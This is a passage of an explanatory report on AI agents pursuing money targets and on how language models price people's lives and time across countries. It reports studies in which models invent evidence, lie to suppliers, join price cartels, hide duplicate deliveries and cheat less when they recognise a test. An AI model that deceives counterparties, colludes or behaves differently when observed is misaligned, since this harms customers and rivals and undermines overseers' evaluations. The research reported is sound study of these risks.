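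More accurate cost predictions would not have helped either. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that a model can be accurate, reproducible and fair by formal tests and still have the wrong target. Impact Pro predicted cost well for both groups, but even perfect predictions would have ranked the patient who spent $7,200 below the equally sick patient who spent $9,000.

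## AI agents told to maximise money

Unlike Impact Pro, which only predicted medical spending, an AI agent told to make money can act to increase the amount it makes, by writing to customers, setting prices or deciding what to tell the board. A developer can give an agent this aim by training a model on sales or profit, or a company can add an instruction such as "maximise profit" to a finished model's prompt. Training applies much more optimisation pressure, because it reinforces whatever brought a reward over thousands of attempts. But an instruction costs nothing, and any company can write one.

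### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played the audience, 20 simulated people who chose between two competing messages each time.

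In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person thought of the two messages. The researchers told the models to stay truthful, and had GPT-4o compare each message with its source to check for misconduct. The table shows the results for text feedback on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 percent of contests.

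| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misdescribed product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misdescribed product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
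| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements increased from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

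The paper's headline figures overstate how closely success and deception are linked. The paper pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The 14 percent rise is also only about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024, which could be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss.

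Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers. Training on popular messages may encourage a more detailed and confident style, which adds false details whether or not they help. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase in deception comes from selecting popular ones.

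The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. Only a few of the descriptions contained false claims, so this doesn't show that those claims persuaded people.

### Training models to bargain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used money itself as the reward. Suppose a buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2.00, and a seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1.00 difference is the surplus they divide. In each round of the simulation, both sides make an offer and send a message. Once the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. If they never agree, both get nothing.

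The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own share. When the seller was given both limits and the buyer only its own, training the seller raised the price by 35 to 47 percent of the surplus, or 35 to 47 cents for the rice. A judge model rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even to its own disadvantage. Training lowered the seller's rating by up to 0.72. With one training method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have been better off refusing the deal.

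When one model learned to play both buyer and seller against itself, it made fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus. Each agent's own earnings were a poor proxy for trade that benefits both sides.

Models can also be misleading without such training. When they knew more than the other side, five off-the-shelf models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The less informed side still usually got the better price, because it opened with bolder offers. Some of the misleading behaviour was ordinary haggling. One seller who would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", which few people would consider fraud.

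### Reducing the harm from training

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to keep a persuasive model honest. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. This is similar to a sales commission, which also rewards people for changing minds, although the models' reward was not money. Because each trial has a fixed list of evidence, it is fairly easy to see when a model invents some.

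After training, the models raised a sceptical juror's belief from 10 percent to about 96 percent. They also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one before training. They invented more when selling houses too, a task they had not trained on. Not all of this was deliberate, since the models became worse during training at recognising that their inventions were not in the evidence.

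The researchers first tried telling the models which tactics were unacceptable and showing them honest examples. This initially reduced misconduct by up to 45 percent, but the effect wore off as training continued. Some models listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them anyway. Models taught to detect invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but they used nearly as many forbidden tactics as before.

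Penalties worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic in a trial, the number of such tactics fell by 55 to 72 percent. But persuasiveness improved by only 26 to 49 percent, compared with about 75 percent for the smaller model and 130 percent for the larger one when trained without penalties.

The penalty discourages a lie only when it is larger than the gain from lying. A penalty of 0.3 leaves the model worse off if inventing a witness raises the juror's belief by 0.2, but the model is still better off if the lie raises belief by 0.4. And because the penalty applies once for each type of tactic, a model that has invented one witness incurs no further penalty for inventing a second. The 55 to 72 percent figure also calls for caution because the same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so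 some of the apparent improvement may come from misconduct that it failed to notice.

Developers can also adjust a model after training. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in Llama's internal activity that distinguished lying from honesty. Shifting this activity towards honesty made a simulated salesperson more truthful but worse at selling. Even so, at a given level of honesty, it sold more than a version the researchers controlled only through prompts. All four groups trained or adjusted small models and relied mostly on simulated opponents, so the size of the trade-off may not carry over to larger models. But in the sales and persuasion tests, the methods that made models more honest also made them somewhat less successful, and a company that keeps only the version of its agent that sells the most will tend to discard the honest one.

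### Telling a model to maximise profit

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an instruction alone changes a model's judgement. Eight models acted as a financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each had to review a document about a possible safety problem, rate how serious it was, and say whether the board should know. The study ran 3,600 trials, changing only one paragraph of the prompt. A third of the trials omitted this paragraph. In another third, it began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability", and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing important risks. The rest used a similar paragraph that also described the costs of both mistakes.

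The first profit paragraph raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and reduced recommendations to tell the board from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The paragraph that described both costs raised dismissals by 5.4 points and reduced recommendations to tell the board to 66.0 percent.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Results for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B barely changed. With the first paragraph, dismissals rose by about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and by 12 for DeepSeek-R1. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it was allowed to reason for longer. All eight models are less capable than the leading ones of late 2026, so the average is a poor guide to what a company would see today.

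The models almost always mentioned the risk, but the paragraph changed how they reasoned about money. Without it, they cited money as a reason to escalate in 56 percent of their reasoning traces, for instance because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. With it, they did so in 46 percent, and the share of traces in which they used money to justify dismissing the risk rose from 24 to 36 percent. They also rated the same problems as less serious. This is motivated reasoning, according to So, but the form did not specify whether "severity" meant harm to people or to the business, and a model told to care about profit might reasonably assume the latter.

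It is less clear that the models got anything wrong, because So deliberately chose borderline cases. In one, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but this was below the company's threshold of five for telling the board, and the accident rate was below the industry average. In another, a factory's third shift reported far more near misses than the others, and the manager credited a good reporting culture. A careful reviewer could escalate either case or let it go. When the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model escalated it under every prompt. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can change which borderline cases models escalate, but not which ones they should escalate.

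A second experiment makes it doubtful that profit was the specific cause. It removed the warning about routine matters and compared different objectives on four models, with 360 trials for each.

| Objective in the prompt | Change in risk-dismissing judgements (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 |
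| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit and safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The difference between maximising profit and serving stakeholders is about seven trials out of 360, which could easily be chance. The paper counts nearly all of these objectives as serving profit, and argues that what an objective aims at matters, because the safety objective had no effect. But "stakeholders" usually include workers and neighbours, and "reasonable diligence" sounds like advice to be careful. Another explanation is that any businesslike objective makes a model act like an experienced manager who doesn't bother the board with minor matters. The safety result shows that adding an objective doesn't always have this effect, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

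This is arguably worse for a company than So's own reading, because deleting the word "profit" from a prompt might change very little. It is also weaker evidence against money measures than the paper's title suggests.

### Businesses scored by their bank balance

An agent that runs a business for a year has many more ways to make money than one that reviews a single document. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

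The score doesn't distinguish between refusing a customer a $2 refund and saving $2 through better purchasing, because both add the same amount to the balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares several recent models.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
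| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, but never colluded |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda and then told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's rates. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries into its notes so that it would do the same next time.

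Behaviour has not improved steadily with each new model. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had fixed prices, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and overcharged rivals who were desperate for stock. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models and did not deceive anyone, but also made less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models, which had deceived others and sought power. Opus 5 later set a then-record balance while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time.

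GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model in the table without lying, although the Claude results alone suggest that honesty costs money. Astra may be better at business, and a less scrupulous version might have earned even more. To measure the cost of honesty, Andon Labs would have to compare versions of one model that differed only in honesty. The balances are also rough averages of a few runs. Opus 5's has a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is more than its lead over Opus 5.5.

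All these models had the same score to maximise, yet they behaved very differently. Whether a money target leads to fraud therefore depends a good deal on the model, and developers can influence how a model behaves. But good conduct in one test may not carry over to another, even within a family of models. In So's experiment, profit instructions barely affected some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, while larger Claude models lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench.

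### Human sellers have the same incentives

Human sellers also exaggerate, companies fix prices, and managers keep bad news from their boards. None of these experiments compares models with people doing the same job for the same reward, so they can't show that AI agents are less honest than the people they might replace. Llama misdescribed about 2 percent of products before training, and some human advertisers may well do worse.

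The law applies in both cases. US consumer law bans deceptive sales practices, and the invented silicone watch case could violate it. Price-fixing is a crime in many countries. A company cannot avoid responsibility just because software wrote the message. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts.

In one respect, the law should work better against AI agents than against people, because agents can leave a complete record of their emails and often of their reasoning. A note that says to hide duplicate deliveries would be strong evidence against a human manager. But the records help only if someone checks them. The supplier who matched the invented soda price had no reason to suspect anything, and a company that profits from its agent's lies has little reason to search for them. Human employees also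 risk losing their jobs or going to prison, whereas penalties for an agent's conduct fall on the company and will deter misconduct only if the company then checks and corrects the agent.

Honesty training helps some models, as GPT-6 Astra shows, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. GPT-6 Sol, from the same developer, lied. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that later training on persuasion can also make a model less honest unless the reward penalises lying. A company that trains an honest model further on sales figures should therefore not assume that it will stay honest.

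The comparison with human sellers is a good argument against seeing profit-seeking AI as uniquely wicked, but agents still need checks like those placed on people. Societies built up audits, consumer laws and professional rules because people with sales targets could not be trusted without them. One model can also write to far more customers than any salesperson.

### From simulations to real customers

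Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench to give agents reasons to misbehave and see whether they do so without prompting, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of its conference talk. This is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but it means the rate of lying in the test is not an estimate of how often a deployed agent would lie.

Recent models can also recognise tests. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and came 12th.

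In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the same model a different kind of test, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. This was one task and a couple of days' work, but it suggests that good conduct in a simulation is now weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Bad conduct in a simulation is also harder to interpret, because a model may be more willing to lie to suppliers it believes are fictional.

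Real agents may have closer supervision than simulated ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had so few real vending machines that its staff could check almost every customer conversation. They could not read everything the agents wrote, so they also used language models to monitor the agents. A company with thousands of agents would depend mostly on automated checks.

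The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and received no human help. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, which removed some of the opportunities for misconduct seen in Vending-Bench.

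All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude's businesses made 11 sales but lost $203 on average, mostly because one that printed funeral programmes lost $503. An agent that had left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Profit was a poor measure of who could run a business over so short a period, because new companies usually spend money before they earn any.

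## How language models price people's lives and time

Andon Labs gave its vending agents an explicit money target. A language model can also treat some people's lives or time as worth more than others' when nobody has given it a price for either. Researchers measure this by using the model's choices to estimate implied exchange rates, or how much of one thing it values the same as one unit of another, such as how many lives in one country it would trade for one life in another.

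### How researchers compute the rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and made them choose one. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. Each utility has a random part because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries.

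To compare different quantities of a good, they fitted a curve to its utilities:

utility of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of one unit, and *a* measures how strongly the model's choices respond to larger numbers.

Suppose a model chooses between saving lives in two invented countries, Arland and Borland. Both countries' curves have *a* = 0.3, but *b* is 0 for Arland and 0.69 for Borland.

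| Lives saved | Utility in Arland | Utility in Borland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.38 | 2.07 |

One life in Borland has the same utility as ten in Arland, so the implied exchange rate is ten to one. When *a* is the same for both goods, the rate is

rate = e^(difference in *b* / *a*) = e^(0.69 / 0.3) ≈ 10

The rate depends heavily on *a*. If the model's choices responded twice as strongly to numbers, making *a* 0.6, the same difference in *b* would give a rate of only about three to one. A large rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to numbers.

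A rate of ten to one also makes the model's choices sound more decisive than they are. If the random parts of any two utilities have a combined variance of 1, this model chooses one life in Borland over one in Arland about 75 percent of the time. It also chooses ten lives in Arland over one life there only 75 percent of the time. A person who saved one Arlander instead of ten a quarter of the time would seem more confused about numbers than prejudiced about nationality.

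### What GPT-4o's choices implied

Mazeika and colleagues found that, in its choices, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist's. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring any country's people.

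GPT-4o's rates value lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States, which is the reverse of the countries' order by income. The studies behind the 1995 climate dispute, by contrast, put a higher value on lives in rich countries. But Japan, which is also rich, doesn't fit GPT-4o's pattern, so its rates don't simply favour the poor.

The models' choices were largely consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or added typing errors. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the team worked, now applies the method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and publishes the results on a dashboard.

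The answers are hard to interpret because the question describes the options as observations about the world and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers. News that someone saved ten lives in Pakistan may imply that the country's hospitals are improving, while the same news from the United States implies very little. A model could choose Pakistan for that reason without treating a Pakistani life as worth more.

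### When models can answer "no preference"

A more serious problem is that the models had to favour one side. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, where every available answer favoured one country's lives to some degree, GPT-4o again rated some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" for every pair.

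Mazeika and colleagues have a partial reply, because a model can show indifference even in a forced choice. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over a car, but between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders gives an even split, which the method counts as indifference. GPT-4o's choices between countries did not all average out to even splits, so it does seem to favour some countries over others when forced to choose.

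The neutral answers might also occur because developers train models to avoid discriminatory statements. A model could then state no preference and still favor some nationalities, much as an employer can sincerely deny any bias and still hire unevenly. The two results are consistent if GPT-4o treats lives as equal when it can and uses nationality only to break a tie. That would still be worrying in a system that has to break many ties, but much less so than a literal reading of the ten-to-one figure.

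Other models often give neutral answers too. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 percent. The study did not ask about lives, but it did test how well the models' stated preferences predicted their choices in detailed dilemmas. When models could decline to state a preference, the preferences they still stated predicted their forced choices better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared once a neutral answer was available, which puts it among the weakest kind of preference.

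A model that ranks options consistently may still give unreliable exchange rates between them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models what a described customer would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. It should also estimate that the customer would prefer the first flight until it cost $100 more than the second. The two kinds of estimate persistently disagreed, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce both. The study did not test exchange rates between lives, but those rates also depend on how much more one life is valued than another, not only on which is ranked higher.

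### Whether the rankings affect behaviour

A model's ranking of outcomes in a questionnaire matters mainly if it changes what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They gave seven models forced choices about the lives of people from different countries and religions, animal species, and policies. Rankings fitted to the models' answers correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, so the answers were consistent.

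The researchers then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other models judged which entry was better without seeing the sponsor's promise. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

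| Prompt | Compared with | Share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Funds a highly ranked outcome | Funds a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to perform well | No urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds a harmful cause | Names no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is no different from chance. The models produced better work when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of saving people they had ranked highly made no difference. They did worse work for causes that developers had probably trained them to reject, such as a harmful project, so a promised outcome can affect quality in extreme cases.

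A preference could affect more than a model's effort. A model that writes equally well for every country might still recommend one country's charity over another's. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found stable preferences that were stronger in more capable models. A preference for technical jobs over real estate is very different from a preference between nationalities, but these results make it unsafe to assume that models' rankings never affect what they do.

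### The price of an hour's wait

Pricing time is a more ordinary task for an assistant than pricing lives. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that were told to manage a user's appointments. The user has arrived for an appointment, has nothing else to do that day, and can get a partial refund for waiting an extra hour in a room with snacks. The model must accept or refuse for the user. The researchers changed only the user's country, covering 193 countries, and tried 49 refunds from $1 to $25. They estimated the refund at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

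Averaged over the five models and three wordings of the prompt, that refund was $7.50 for African countries, $12.20 for European ones, and between $8.70 and $9.30 for the other continents. The amounts differed widely between models.

| Model | Africa | Europe | Variation between countries explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
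| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

DeepSeek's and GLM's valuations followed national income closely and changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt. The other three models' valuations were much less stable. Mistral valued an hour at $25 in all 193 countries under one wording, and GPT-5.4 mini gave nearly the same figure everywhere under another. Because the researchers capped values at $25, some true differences may be larger than the table shows.

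There is a good case for taking income into account here. Someone who earns $2 an hour gains from a $5 refund for an hour's wait, while someone who earns $30 an hour may well prefer not to wait. An assistant that refused the $5 for both, to treat them equally, would cost the poorer user more than two hours' pay. Economists also link the value of time to income. Research cited by He and colleagues puts the value of time in low- and middle-income countries at about half of after-tax wages.

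The same figure becomes unfair when it is used to decide who has to wait. Suppose an online clinic is running an hour late and must delay either a patient in Africa or one in Europe. A scheduler that used GLM's averages to keep compensation low would delay the African patient every time, because that costs $1.10 instead of $6.30. If the clinic pays no compensation, the patient gets nothing for the wait. Either patient would lose an hour, and a low income doesn't make someone less entitled to be seen on time. Using willingness to pay to choose who waits would be unfair for the same reason.

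National averages are also a poor guide to a particular user. The prompt did not mention the user's income, so a surgeon in Lagos gets the same valuation as a street trader there. The models' valuations also don't follow national economies evenly. He and colleagues compared them with what each country's GDP per person would predict, after adjusting for local prices. On average, only 24 percent of South American countries and 28 percent of Asian ones had valuations above the prediction, compared with just over half in Europe and Africa. Even someone who thinks the value of time should follow income would therefore have reason to complain. The researchers take no position on what would be fair, and note that pricing the refunds in local currency might change the results.

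### When models favour poorer people

In other tasks, a low income can help. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) put five models in the role of a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. When requests came one at a time, every model approved all of them, whatever the requester's country. The models then had to choose between two requesters of equal rank, one from the Global North and one from the Global South.

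| Model | Chose the Global South requester | Estimate if both countries were equally rich |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models chose mostly by income, favouring requesters from poorer countries. When one Global South country was ten times as rich as another, the odds that these models would choose the richer country's requester were nine to ten times lower. They rarely chose people from Qatar or Kuwait, rich countries that the study also counted as Global South. The two small models favoured the Global North regardless of the countries' incomes, though Llama's answers also depended heavily on which requester came first in the prompt.

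Favouring the poorer country is a defensible way to break a tie over a paywalled article, since a researcher there is less likely to have a library that subscribes. By contrast, real researchers in an earlier experiment that AlDahoul and colleagues describe were less likely to send articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones. But favouring the poorer country still means guessing about a person from a national average. Claude declined to choose in about 3 percent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination.

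Models can also infer a person's circumstances from an address. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms and changed only the details about the patient's circumstances. The symptoms were two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can indicate dangerous pressure inside the skull. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23 percent of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room, but 73 percent of those who had no insurance or lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63 percent of patients with private insurance and all of those with none. Wong reports a similar but smaller effect for GPT-5.4 mini, but this is doubtful because that model's lowest rate, 87 percent, was for a patient who worked two jobs and had no insurance.

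When the only clue was a US ZIP code, Gemini still sent 75 percent of patients from poor areas and 64 percent from rich ones. The rate was higher for the poor area in all six pairs of areas. Claude showed no difference, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no consistent one.

Sending poorer patients to the emergency room more often may be sensible, because US emergency rooms have to treat people who can't pay, and a patient without insurance may struggle to see a specialist. But the visit can leave that patient with a large bill. These symptoms need urgent attention in anyone, so the richer patients got the more dangerous advice. The test covered only one set of symptoms, and the pattern may not hold for others, such as chest pain.

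### What would show an effect on real decisions

Knowing that a model responds to income is not enough to predict whom it will favour. GPT-4o rated nationalities equally on one scale and unequally on another, and chose researchers from poorer countries when it could help only one researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to national income when sharing articles but ignored ZIP codes in triage. Changing a few words made Mistral value everyone's hour at the same price.

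A more convincing test would start with a decision that organisations already delegate to a model, such as settling refund claims. Researchers would submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's country or income, and repeat them in several wordings. They would allow every answer the real system allows, including paying both people the same or passing the claim to a human. This matters because, in the professor experiment, the models showed preferences only when they could not approve both requests. Researchers would have to compare the models' decisions, not their explanations, which may reveal nothing. Across 2,100 responses in the ZIP code test, Gemini never mentioned income, cost or location.

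Even if a model's exchange rates predicted its payments, something else could explain both, such as a general tendency to help people in need. Researchers could test this by changing the rates and seeing whether the payments changed too. Mazeika and colleagues changed a small Llama model's forced choices by retraining it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent, but they did not test whether it then treated people differently in a practical task.

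All the studies of time, articles and triage used invented cases, so they can't show how often real people have lost money or care because of where they live. Organisations that already use models for such decisions could find out fairly cheaply by taking a sample of past cases, changing only the country or address, and having the model decide each one again.

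## What designers can do

When an organisation finds that its model treats people differently because of their country or income, what it should change depends on what went wrong. Hospitals that used Impact Pro needed a model trained to predict something other than spending, because spending was a poor measure of illness however cautiously they used the score. A vending agent that lies to suppliers needs limits on how it makes money, since its count of that money is already accurate.

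### Choosing a better measure

The easiest step is to write down the goal before looking at the available data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents a checklist for hospitals built around this step. Whoever fills it in states what the model predicts and how the hospital will use it, gathers evidence that it works, and answers 11 questions about possible bias. The first question is whether what the model predicts is a suitable proxy for patients' health or needs. The researchers applied the checklist to four common models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. All four raised concerns at the first question, because returning to hospital depends on insurance and access to care as well as on illness. Designers can use a checklist like this to catch a bad proxy before anyone trains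 a model, but not to measure how much harm the proxy would do.

A designer can also test whether a finished score predicts the wrong thing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test for scores meant to predict something nobody can observe, such as whether an applicant will thrive at law school. The designer lists some outcomes the score may predict, such as good first-year grades, good final grades and passing the bar exam, and one it should not, such as the applicant's race. Each outcome must be a yes or a no.

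The tester uses one part of the data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome, and another part to calculate a penalty for each person and outcome. The penalty grows as the probability gets further from what happened. The tester then ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and averages the forbidden outcome's rank across people. Finally, the tester shuffles the penalties between outcomes many times to see how often the forbidden outcome would rank that low by chance. If that is rare, the score passes. A score that doesn't pass may still be sound, because the sample may have been too small.

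Coston applied the test to a model that used entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict first-year law school grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of applicants and the best-predicted for 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. A version trained to hide race also failed.

The race result should be interpreted cautiously because 93 percent of the applicants were white. After conversion, a model that gave everyone the same score would give each applicant a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of having above-median grades. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a white applicant's penalty would be −ln(0.93), or 0.07, for race and −ln(0.5), or 0.69, for grades. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for 93 percent of applicants, although the score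 contains no information about anyone. The conversion step removes only part of the effect of differences in how common each outcome is, though Coston presents it as removing the effect entirely.

Other evidence suggests that the original model did pick up race. A randomly chosen white applicant outscored a randomly chosen non-white one 89 percent of the time, while an applicant with above-median first-year grades outscored one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time. These figures don't depend on how common each group is. The failure of the version trained to hide race is harder to interpret. Testers could avoid the problem by measuring how much better the score predicts each outcome than a constant guess does. With that change, a hospital could usefully check whether a score for medical need predicts later illness better than it predicts private insurance.

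The test also has a threshold of its own. Coston applied it to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and asked whether it predicted rearrest better than race. To pass, COMPAS needed a p-value of at most 0.025, and it got 0.0255. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the score really predicted rearrest no better than race.)

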